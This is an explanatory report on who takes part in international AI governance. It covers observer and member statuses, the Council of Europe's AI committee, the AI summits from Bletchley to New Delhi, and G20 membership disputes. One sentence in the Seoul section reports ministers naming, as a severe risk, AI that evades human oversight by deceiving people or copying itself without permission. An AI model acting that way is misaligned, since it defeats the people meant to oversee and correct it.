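# Who takes part in international AI governance: members, observers and regional bodies

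## What member, observer, guest, signatory and party mean

International AI governance consists of the meetings, declarations, standards and treaties through which governments try to agree on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. No single forum runs it. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023) counted more than 50 active international initiatives, nearly a quarter of them within the United Nations system. Among the state-led initiatives outside the UN, only two aimed at binding cross-border rules: the European Union's AI Act and a treaty then under negotiation at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU.

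Governments, regional organisations, companies and campaign groups all take part in these forums, though rarely on equal terms. The same country can hold a permanent seat in one forum, sit in another for a year at the host's invitation, and sign a treaty that it never ratifies. These all count as taking part, but they give the country quite different powers.

*International Institutional Law* (Schermers and Blokker, 2025), the standard work on the law of international organisations, sorts participants into full, associate, partial and affiliate members, and observers. The categories between full member and observer matter little in AI governance. Associate members, for instance, have limited rights, and lecture slides from the University of Ferrara describe the status as usually reserved for colonies, liberation movements and states that cannot become full members. No general law fixes what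 each category may do. Every organisation has its own institutional rules, although these overlap heavily (Blokker, 2007, *Recht van internationale organisaties*). The definitions below therefore describe what is usual, and a body's own rules prevail where they differ.

A full member has a permanent right to attend a body's meetings, speak and take part in its decisions. An observer has an ongoing place at the meetings and can usually speak, but takes no part in the decisions. A guest attends one meeting or one year of meetings at the host's invitation and has no right to return.

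The remaining terms describe a state's relation to a finished text. An endorsing state has put its name to a non-binding declaration. A signatory has signed a treaty but may not yet have ratified it. A party has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. A state can be an observer during a treaty's negotiation and later become a party to it.

### Which rights go with which status

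It helps to split participation into the separate things a participant may do, roughly in the order in which a text comes into being.

| | Full member | Observer | Guest | Endorsing state | Signatory | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attend | Yes, permanently | Yes, once admitted | One meeting or one year | – | – | Usually, at meetings of the parties |
| See drafts | Yes | Usually | If the host shares them | – | – | Usually, of amendments |
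| Speak | Yes | Usually, sometimes only with the chair's leave | Usually | – | – | Usually, at meetings of the parties |
| Propose text | Yes | Sometimes, with a member's backing | Rarely | – | – | Usually, amendments |
| Block or vote | Yes | No | No | – | – | Usually, on amendments |
| Put its name to the result | Yes | If the text is open to it | If the text is open to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duties under the result | Only through a binding decision or a treaty it joins | Only through a treaty it joins | Only through a treaty it joins | No | Only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Yes |

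A dash means that the status itself carries no such right. An endorsing state may well have helped write the declaration, but it would have done so as a member, observer or guest. It may also have endorsed the text without being present for the drafting.

Of these terms, "observer" varies most in meaning from body to body. The Organization of American States (OAS) sends its documents to its permanent observers and lets them speak if the presiding officer agrees. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which works with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, includes business leaders, trade unions and civil society groups as observers in its main working body. They contribute to the discussions but have no decision-making power, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

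### Consensus, voting and the observer's influence

Under consensus, a body adopts a text without a vote, and only if no full member objects. A member that dislikes a sentence but stays silent lets it through. Under majority voting, the body can adopt a text over the objections of the outvoted members.

If a body has 47 members, all present and voting, a two-thirds majority takes 32 votes, so 16 members can block a text. Under consensus, one objection is enough to block it. GPAI admits new countries by consensus of its existing members, so any of the 46 countries or the European Union can keep an applicant out.

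An observer's objection does not count under either rule, but an observer can work through members, whose objections do. It can read the draft, explain to a friendly delegation why a clause will cause trouble, and offer better wording for that delegation to propose as its own. Consensus makes it unusually easy to keep something out this way, because the observer needs to convince only one member. Getting a new clause in is much harder, since every member has to tolerate it.

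A non-member also has influence when the members want its signature, because the drafters then have a reason to write something it can sign. But it cannot stop the members from adopting a text it dislikes, and can only decline to join.

Outsiders shape the work of organisations in practice. *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* (2023) describes non-member states contributing to organisations in much the way members do. India, for example, contributed to OECD standards on taxation and corporate governance without belonging to the OECD. Examples like this show that outsiders have influence, but they are less useful for judging how much, because nobody can observe the standards the OECD would have written without India.

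### Declarations and treaties

A treaty differs from a declaration in that the states agreeing to it mean to create legal duties. The two can otherwise look much alike, since both may have numbered paragraphs, speak of commitments and end with a long list of countries.

The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is drafting guidance on how to tell whether an international agreement is legally binding. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out the draft that the Commission's drafting committee had reached by June 2026. Under the draft, a clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify what the states intended. Without such a clause, one has to weigh the other evidence as a whole, including the circumstances in which the states adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The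 title does not settle the matter. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, the International Court of Justice examined the other evidence even though the text was called a "memorandum of understanding".

The word "normally" is a compromise. Some members of the Commission thought a non-binding clause should create a presumption that the agreement is not binding. Others objected that the rest of the text might contradict the clause. For instance, an agreement could disclaim all legal force but include a procedure for settling legal disputes. The committee used "normally" to give the clause great weight while leaving room for such cases. It also chose to call those who join a non-binding agreement "participants", because "parties" is a term from treaty law.

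Fife notes that non-binding agreements may help in interpreting a treaty and can have binding effects under a country's own law. But a government does not break international law merely by ignoring a non-binding declaration it endorsed. The consequences are political and depend on whether anyone chooses to complain.

### Signing, ratifying and acceding

Joining a treaty usually takes two steps, which may be years apart. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes the usual sequence.

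A state first signs the treaty. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign on their own authority, and anyone else needs a document called full powers. Some treaties stay open for signature indefinitely, while others close on a fixed date. Signing usually does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A few treaties let a state take on the full obligations by signature alone, but this is rare when many states are involved.

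After signing, the state ratifies. The time in between allows the government to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. To ratify, the government must deposit a formal instrument with the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and records who has joined. A vote in parliament is not enough by itself, though the press may call it ratification. Ratification generally has no deadline, so a state can remain a signatory for decades. Some treaties use the term "acceptance" or "approval" instead, normally with the same legal effect.

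A state that has not signed a treaty can become a party in one step by depositing an instrument of accession, which has the same effect as ratification. Many treaties allow accession, though often only after the period for signature has closed or the treaty has entered into force. Some require an invitation from the existing parties.

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty, for example by ratifying or acceding to it, is a "contracting State" whether or not the treaty has entered into force. It becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Until a treaty has the ratifications it needs, it can have signatories and contracting states but no parties.

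### One committee, 129 delegations

The Council of Europe's first AI committee shows how these statuses work when their holders all sit in the same room. The Council set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Its mandate ran to the end of 2021. A factsheet from April of that year, the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021), lists 129 representatives:

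- 47 member states (the Council has had 46 since Russia's expulsion in 2022)
- 6 observer states: Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States
- 24 of the Council's own bodies and committees
- 9 international organisations and agencies, three of them from the EU
- 26 internet companies and associations, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft
- 17 human rights, civil society and academic groups

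The company list includes ETNO, a telecoms association, twice, so 25 is the better figure. With either figure, the members made up little more than a third of the delegations.

The Council of Europe uses some of these words in its own way. *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), the committee's mandate, lists the EU and five of the observer states under "participants" and uses "observers" for companies and civil society groups. It does not list Israel, which the successor committee's mandate puts under "observers", alongside the companies. All of them were observers in the ordinary sense, since they had seats but no vote.

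Each of the Council of Europe's 47 member states had one vote in CAHAI. They elected the chair and the bureau, a small group that prepared the meetings but could not decide matters of substance. The Council paid the travel costs of one representative from each state. Its *Resolution CM/Res(2011)24 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2011) limited voting in ad hoc committees such as CAHAI to procedural matters. On substance, the committee had to make recommendations unanimously or, if it could not, by majority with the dissenting opinions recorded, so one government alone could not block a recommendation.

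The six observer states could attend meetings closed to the public. They were entitled to receive the agenda and working documents at least 20 days ahead, under the same arrangements as members. They could also make proposals, which could go to a vote if a member sponsored them. Because the committee did not vote on substance, sponsorship probably mattered mainly as a sign that a member state was prepared to defend the proposal. The observer states paid their own expenses.

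On paper, companies and civil society groups had the same powers as the observer states. The United States, for example, was under the same restrictions as Homo Digitalis, a small Greek digital rights group. Homo Digitalis took part for more than 18 months in the plenary sessions and in the working groups on policy and on legal frameworks. Its place in those groups put it close to the drafting, but we can't tell from this access how much of the wording came from outside the governments.

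These delegations differed in how they were admitted. The mandate named the observer states (except Israel), the EU and the Council's partner internet companies in advance. A civil society group generally had to apply, and the members had to accept it unanimously, as they did with the Dutch group ALLAI. If they could not agree, two-thirds of them could refer the application to the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, which decided by a two-thirds majority. A non-member state without observer status at the Council needed the ministers' approval from the start.

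Once CAHAI's successor had written the Council of Europe's AI convention, the United States and Israel could sign it, but Microsoft and Homo Digitalis could not. The Council's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page records that the two countries signed in September 2024, although neither is a member state.

Since January 2022, the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) has expressly entitled participants and observers to committee documents on an equal basis with members, though they still have no vote.

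### The forums and how a state gets in

- AI summits (diplomatic conferences that usually end in a non-binding declaration): the host sends an invitation, and each government then decides whether to endorse the text.
- The G7 and G20 (informal groups with fixed members): a non-member comes only as a guest of that year's host.
- The Council of Europe AI convention (a treaty): a state signs and ratifies it, or accedes, in some cases only by invitation.
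- United Nations bodies (parts of an organisation open in principle to every state): a state takes its seat by virtue of UN membership.
- The Global Partnership on AI (a partnership within the OECD's orbit): a country applies, and the existing members decide by consensus.
- The international network of AI safety institutes (technical cooperation on testing AI models): a government takes part through its own testing institute.
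- The World AI Cooperation Organization (an intergovernmental organisation that China proposed in 2025, with Shanghai as its home): a state chooses to join.
- The European Union, the African Union and ASEAN (regional bodies, which sometimes hold seats of their own in the forums above): a state has to belong to the region, and Morocco's request to join the European project failed on that ground.

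## AI summits: the host invites and each government decides whether to endorse

The United Kingdom held the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed in May 2024, with the UK as co-chair, then France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Switzerland plans to hold the next one in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028.

The AI summit series has no charter, members or secretariat, and no government has a right to attend. The host decides whom to invite, chooses the subject and runs the drafting of the summit text. It also chooses the summit's name, which has changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, then AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit. Each government decides whether to endorse the text.

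### From invitation to endorsement

The British government set the agenda for the Bletchley summit before the guest list. It published five objectives on 4 September, two months before the meeting, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Four concerned the safety of frontier AI and the fifth concerned its benefits. Two envoys of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, then began talks with other governments and leading AI developers, the UK government said at the time. Clifford planned for about 100 people because the venue was small and he wanted to keep the discussion focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people attended.

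The invitation to China caused the most argument. Some British lawmakers did not want a rival power in meetings about sensitive technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers, according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*.

An invitation to a summit covers only that summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as confirmed attendees 27 foreign governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and other organisations, mostly from the technology industry. For the next summit, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments including the two hosts, 3 multilateral organisations, 9 academic and civil society bodies, and 18 companies and industry groups. The Council of Europe and UNESCO, the UN's agency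 for education, science and culture, attended the 2023 summit but are missing from the Seoul list, and neither had a rule it could use to claim a place.

Governments do most of the drafting before a summit begins. Paris is the clearest example because the European Union left written records. A working group on AI governance had met for seven months beforehand. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, it included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups. Its task was to look for points of consensus and survey the field.

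On 5 February 2025 the Council of the European Union, where the member governments sit, opened a written vote on whether the EU should endorse the summit statement. By the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all the governments had agreed that the European Commission should endorse it on the EU's behalf, as the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. Italy voted in favour but reserved its position on joining one of the initiatives in the statement, for lack of detail.

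A government that wanted to influence the Paris text needed to be involved well before the meeting. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version the Council circulated on 7 February, already describes the summit in the past tense. It opens by saying that participants from "XX countries" gathered in Paris, with the number still to be filled in. The version the French presidency released on 11 February, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has only one substantive change. It replaces a sentence about having "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, apparently a reference to the working group's map, with one that only takes note of discussions in other forums. It also adds two footnotes.

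Once the text is drafted, the host calls for endorsements and keeps a list of them, sometimes with mistakes. There is no signing ceremony or depositary, as there would be for a treaty. The first Paris list has 73 numbered entries, includes Estonia twice, and mixes governments with the UN, the OECD, a European consumer organisation and the AI company Hugging Face. A later copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia and omits the other organisations, leaving 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action counted 61 countries. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported that the French presidency had told Reuters more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so each count may have been correct when it was made.

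Governments can endorse a declaration much later than that, taking the text as it stands. New Zealand was on the British list of confirmed attendees at Bletchley but was not among the declaration's original endorsers. It joined on 23 October 2024, almost a year later.

### Bletchley's second day

All the governments at Bletchley took part in the first day, on 1 November 2023, and agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU at the end. The attendee list also comes to 28 countries with the UK added, but Chile is only among the endorsers and New Zealand was at first only among the attendees. The British government last updated the attendee list the day before the summit, so Chile may have confirmed late.

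On the second day, Sunak convened "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met the other ministers, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Sunak's group dealt with the summit's most concrete business, the testing of new AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The companies taking part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were due to join by video, according to The National (2023).

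China was not in this group, but it stayed past the first day, contrary to what some people assumed at the time. The Chinese science ministry told Reuters that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day. Wu was not on Britain's list of participants or in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* treats the ministerial meeting as the one that Sunak chaired. Given the programme, it seems more likely that Wu was with Donelan and the other ministers.

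Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said the day before that "like-minded countries" would work together in some sessions and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Reuters mentions two other possible explanations: Wu was junior to the others at the senior meeting, and China did not back the testing plan. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not backed it. If that was the reason for China's absence, the absence was partly its own choice, but it is unclear from the public record whether anyone offered it a place.

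The smaller group agreed on more than the declaration contained. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, and companies would support independent testing of their next models. Governments also planned to share results, when safe and appropriate, with other countries where a company was going to deploy the model. Kenya or Brazil, for instance, might receive test results for a model in use there, though neither had a say in how the testing would work.

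Britain published all this as a chair's statement, which is the host's own account of what a meeting agreed. Because nobody needs to sign one, it is quick to produce, but a participant can also more easily give a different account of the discussion.

### Leaders and ministers in Seoul

The Seoul summit had the same two tiers, but they met on separate days. The leaders met by video conference for 90 minutes on 21 May 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The ministers met in person the next day.

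The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), lists ten countries and the EU. The same ten countries had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley. Although the summit series has no members, at least its first two summits in effect had an inner circle.

South Korea and the UK had not invited China to the leaders' session of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, though Beijing had confirmed that an official would attend the ministers' meeting, The Korea Times (2024) reported beforehand. The official attended, and Chinese companies, academics and civil society groups were also at the summit. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the ministerial statement, but China did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" but does not explain why it did not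 endorse the statement.

All 20 governments on the official participant list except China endorsed the ministerial statement. Eight countries that are not on the list also endorsed it: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. According to the programme, in a second page of the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers or officials from 30 countries were due to attend. Either the participant list is incomplete, or some governments endorsed the statement without attending. The British government updated the list three weeks after the summit, so it can't be just an early version.

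The endorsers were otherwise much the same as at Bletchley. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed there but did not this time, and Mexico and New Zealand were new.

### The declarations side by side

The attendance figures below are approximate for Paris and New Delhi, where the hosts gave only totals.

| Text | Date | States attending | Endorsers | Notable refusals or absences | Main commitment |
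|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None announced | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks and keep meeting |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 | 10 countries and the EU | China not invited | Cooperate on AI, with safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
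| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 20 on the participant list, 30 in the programme | 27 countries and the EU | China took part but did not endorse | Work out thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | More than 100 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; other counts go up to 61 countries | United States and United Kingdom | Widen access to AI and narrow digital divides |
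| New Delhi Declaration | Text dated 19 February 2026; endorsers announced 21 February | About 118 | 88 on 21 February, 91 by 24 February, including two international organisations | None by a major AI power | Voluntary principles under seven headings, including wider access to AI resources |

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed every text except the one from Paris. China endorsed Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have therefore both endorsed only two of the five texts: the first, from Bletchley, and the most recent, from New Delhi.

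### Why the US and the UK refused in Paris

France and India, the co-chairs, backed the Paris statement, as did China. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported on the day that the UK and the US would not sign it.

A British government spokesman said that the government agreed with much of the text but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The government also thought the text failed to address harder questions about national security, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On their face, these are complaints that the statement did too little. The prime minister's spokesperson added that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

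The American government gave no immediate reason. Its vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit earlier that day that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vance also said that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The speech probably explains most of the refusal, but the statement contains no regulation. It lists priorities such as openness, inclusion and sustainability, and supports discussions at the UN. An American objection to those priorities or to the UN's role would fit the facts just as well as an objection to regulation.

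Only announced refusals can be identified this way. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but none is on the Canadian copy of the Paris list. They may have objected, stayed away or failed to get clearance in time.

Most of the rise in endorsers, from 28 at Bletchley to 58 in Paris, came from EU member states, which already had a voice through the EU. Six of them endorsed at Bletchley, and all 27 are on the Paris list. Without them, the number rose from 22 to 31. Paris also brought in countries new to the series, including Cambodia, Senegal and Uruguay.

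### New Delhi brings both back

About 118 countries sent delegations to New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published describes a gathering on 19 February, and India announced 88 endorsements two days later. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), but much of the press coverage reported 88 countries. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That made 89 countries, so if all of them attended, roughly a quarter of the countries present did not endorse.

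The United States, China, the EU and the UK were all among the first 88 endorsers, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). The United States and the UK had declined to endorse the previous summit's statement a year earlier.

The New Delhi text may have been easier to accept. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026), from a project on digital policy and civil society, describes its contents as "voluntary principles". The declaration also calls for respect for national sovereignty, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). A government that dislikes international oversight of AI has little to fear from such a text. This explains Britain's return less well, since Britain had complained about vagueness in Paris.

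### What endorsing obliges a government to do

Endorsing a summit text places no legal obligation on a government. The Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts contain no clause disclaiming legal force, so the International Law Commission's draft approach requires looking at other evidence, all of which indicates that they are not binding. None of the three has provisions on ratification, entry into force or dispute settlement, and the EU's governments handled the Paris statement as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

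The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains a promise that is soft even by political standards. Ministers plan to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. They could keep this promise by attending a few meetings and considering a proposal, even if everyone then rejected it.

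Governments still act as if endorsement has consequences. Italy entered a reservation about a platform that nobody could have forced it to join. Britain accepted a day of bad headlines rather than sign a text it mostly agreed with. Presumably both expected someone to hold the wording against them later, at home or in another negotiation.

### Which promises governments followed up

The summits' clearest success is the International AI Safety Report. At Bletchley, all the countries present welcomed a British plan for a report on the "State of the Science" of frontier AI, and the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. According to the UK government, an interim version came out in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full report in January 2025, in time for Paris. A second report appeared shortly before the New Delhi summit, but this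 time the United States withheld its support.

The expert panel that advises Bengio on the report's content draws its members from the 30 nations that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit, together with the UN, the OECD and the EU. The member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still had that composition in July 2025, even though far more countries had attended later summits. Countries that Britain did not invite in 2023 therefore still had no seat on the panel. Australia had a seat but had not yet nominated anyone.

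Governments also followed up on testing, at least by setting up institutes to do it. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The UK government reported that the United States, Japan and Singapore had also launched institutes by the time of the Seoul summit. Leaders at Seoul backed cooperation between the institutes.

The promise on thresholds went worse. It was to decide in advance when an AI model's abilities would make it too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. At Bletchley, some participants had suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it if its capabilities passed certain thresholds. The chair's summary listed this among the "more ambitious policies" for Seoul and Paris to take up.

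In Seoul, the ministers said AI could pose severe risks if it were able to meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies also made related commitments.

The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan to develop them. It commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments "launched there". Officials or the safety institutes may have continued some of the work, but the governments had promised it for the Paris summit and did not present it there. By then the summit had a different host and a guest list several times longer, and the series had no secretariat to put unfinished business on the agenda.

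What each promise required probably also mattered. The science report needed a willing host, a group of scientists and some nominations, while thresholds would have required governments to agree on when a company should hold back a product.

### Whether the series moved away from safety

Critics of the later summits say the series moved away from its original purpose as it grew. The summit texts do show a change of subject. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of losing control over them. The Seoul ministerial statement has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. The Paris statement covers safety in part of one of its six paragraphs, and the only specific danger in that paragraph is to the integrity of information. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of seven headings in the New Delhi Declaration.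 Some commentators thought France and India had both treated their summits mainly as trade events.

The organisers had reasons to broaden the agenda, some of which came from the Bletchley summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*, trade unions and civil society groups called that summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative future risks over harms already happening. Participants at the summit also raised the position of developing countries, which may have little access to AI but will still be affected by it. Before the Seoul summit, the South Korean organisers argued for a "balanced" discussion of AI's risks and benefits. The Paris summit emphasised narrowing inequalities and helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. India made shared benefits its main theme.

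It would be hard to defend inviting a hundred governments to discuss only models that a handful of companies can build, but the agenda could have been broadened without dropping the thresholds. Seoul had all three subjects on its agenda and produced the most specific safety text of the series.

The growth in numbers also cannot explain the whole shift. The agenda widened in Seoul, with largely the same countries as at Bletchley, and attendance rose sharply only in Paris. The host changed every time, and the American government changed in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. With so few summits and so many changes between them, nobody can say how much of the shift came from the longer guest list. A later section discusses the general question of breadth against strength.

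Switzerland will face the same choices in Geneva. Its president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed in February 2026 that the country would host the 2027 summit. Switzerland took part at Bletchley and endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Paris texts, so it has already endorsed the plan for thresholds and could put them back on the agenda. It could also invite all or only some of the New Delhi endorsers, since the summit series has no rule against either.

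## The G7 and G20: fixed members and the host's guests

Members of the G7 and the G20 expect to take part every year, whoever the host is, whereas the AI summits have no members, so no government can claim a place at the next one. In 2026, however, the United States, as host of the G20, excluded one G20 member for the whole year.

| | G7 | G20 |
|---|---|---|
| Member countries | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States | The G7 countries and Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye |
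| Regional bodies with a seat | European Union | European Union, African Union |
| Presidency in 2026 | France | United States |
| Presidency in 2027 | United States | United Kingdom |

The G7 is a group of rich democracies. The G20 began in 1999, after a run of financial crises, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and became a meeting of leaders in 2008. Its members produce about 85% of the world's economic output, according to Dominican Republic Post's *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026). The G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat, and its decisions are voluntary commitments, according to German and Canadian government descriptions quoted in The Citizen's *Will G20 countries help South Africa after US tries to bar it*.

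There is no permanent staff. Instead, the member holding the presidency provides the secretariat for the year and sets the agenda, as Semafor's *South Africa, the G20, and the new US presidency* explains. It also hosts the meetings and invites the guests.

Most of the negotiating takes place below the level of leaders. According to Global Issues' *The G20* (2025), working groups of officials report to the ministers' deputies, who try to narrow the disagreements before the ministers meet. The ministers issue a communiqué if all the participants agree; otherwise, the minister in the chair publishes a summary. These documents feed into the leaders' communiqué at the end of the year.

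The host's guests can outnumber the members. Forty-two countries sent delegations to the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that "the G20 has become the G100". The United States had long planned to cut the number of guests and observers, according to Polity's *Poland to join US-hosted G20 summit as South Africa is shunned* (2025). It did not invite the UN secretary-general or the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to the Miami summit on 14 and 15 December 2026. They had usually attended, but only because earlier hosts invited them.

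### How the United States kept South Africa out

The dispute began while South Africa held the presidency. The American government objected to its theme, "solidarity, equality, sustainability", and President Donald Trump boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. Trump justified the boycott by alleging that South Africa mistreated its white minority, and he made the baseless claim that white farmers were victims of genocide.

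The other members adopted a leaders' declaration without the United States. The United States and South Africa then disagreed about the ceremony in which one host hands over to the next. The United States proposed sending an official from its local embassy, and South Africa refused to let its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, hand over to someone so junior. The handover took place later at a government building. Trump said the dispute was one reason for the decision not to invite South Africa, according to Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026). On social media, he called South Africa "not a country worthy of Membership anywhere".

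The secretary of state, Marco Rubio (2025), made the American case most fully in *America Welcomes a New G20*. Most of it concerns South Africa's conduct at home and abroad: racial quotas, corruption, land confiscation, the treatment of Afrikaners and relations with Iran. Rubio also argued that South Africa is no longer among the 20 largest economies, whereas Poland is. His complaints about the G20 itself were that South Africa had ignored American objections to consensus texts, blocked American contributions to the negotiations and exposed the identities of US officials.

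The G20 has no rule tying membership to economic size, even if South Africa's economy has slipped in the rankings. The United States did not exclude Argentina, whose economy is also smaller than Poland's. The complaint about consensus is stronger. If consensus means that no member objects, South Africa should not have presented a text as agreed while the United States was objecting. Sidiropoulos (2025), in *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, instead concluded from Johannesburg that a member cannot veto a declaration by staying away. The G20 has no written rules that would settle the question.

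South Africa replied that the United States had chosen not to attend the summit. In *President Ramaphosa notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 participation*, the South African Presidency described the country as a member "in its own name and right", whose place depended on all the other members. It blamed the American measures on misinformation and called on the G20 to keep working by consensus, with all members as equals.

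South Africa had the better argument on membership. The journalist Peter Fabricius said in EWN's *Exclusion and support* that the general understanding is that the G20 can admit or expel a member only by consensus. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments could not expel it from the G20 because other members were opposed, according to the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation. Indonesia, the host that year, invited Russia as usual.

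South Africa had the same protection against expulsion, but the host was hostile to it. Rubio's announcement covered the G20's whole year, including the preparatory meetings. In April 2026 the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, was travelling to Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. BusinessTech's *United States delivers another blow to South Africa* (2026) reports that neither he nor the central bank governor could attend the G20 finance meeting there, because the United States had not accredited them. The United States did not need the other members' consent, because accreditation was the host's job.

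A member that cannot attend loses its chance to object, which matters more than missing the social events. South Africa also lost its place in the troika, in which the previous, current and next presidencies are meant to work together to keep the agenda steady from year to year. Sidiropoulos warned that the ban sets a precedent for later hosts.

### Poland's invitation

In September 2025, Trump invited Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, to Miami without saying in what capacity. Rubio went further in December, writing that Poland would "assume its rightful place in the G20". It was unclear at the time whether the United States wanted Poland admitted as a member or would bring it as a guest, according to TimesLIVE's *Rubio suggests Poland take SA’s spot during America’s G20 presidency* (2025).

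A year later, the G20 still had 19 member countries and two regional bodies. As host, the United States could give Poland South Africa's seat for the year, but it could not transfer South Africa's membership. Poland was therefore a guest, and the next host does not have to invite it again.

### South Africa's plan to return in 2027

South Africa decided to wait until Britain took over. Ramaphosa's spokesperson, Vincent Magwenya, jokingly called this a "commercial break", according to Daily Maverick's *South Africa will take a ‘break’ from G20 under Trump, presidency says* (2025). He had said earlier that South Africa would not lobby other members for support, although several had sent messages of solidarity.

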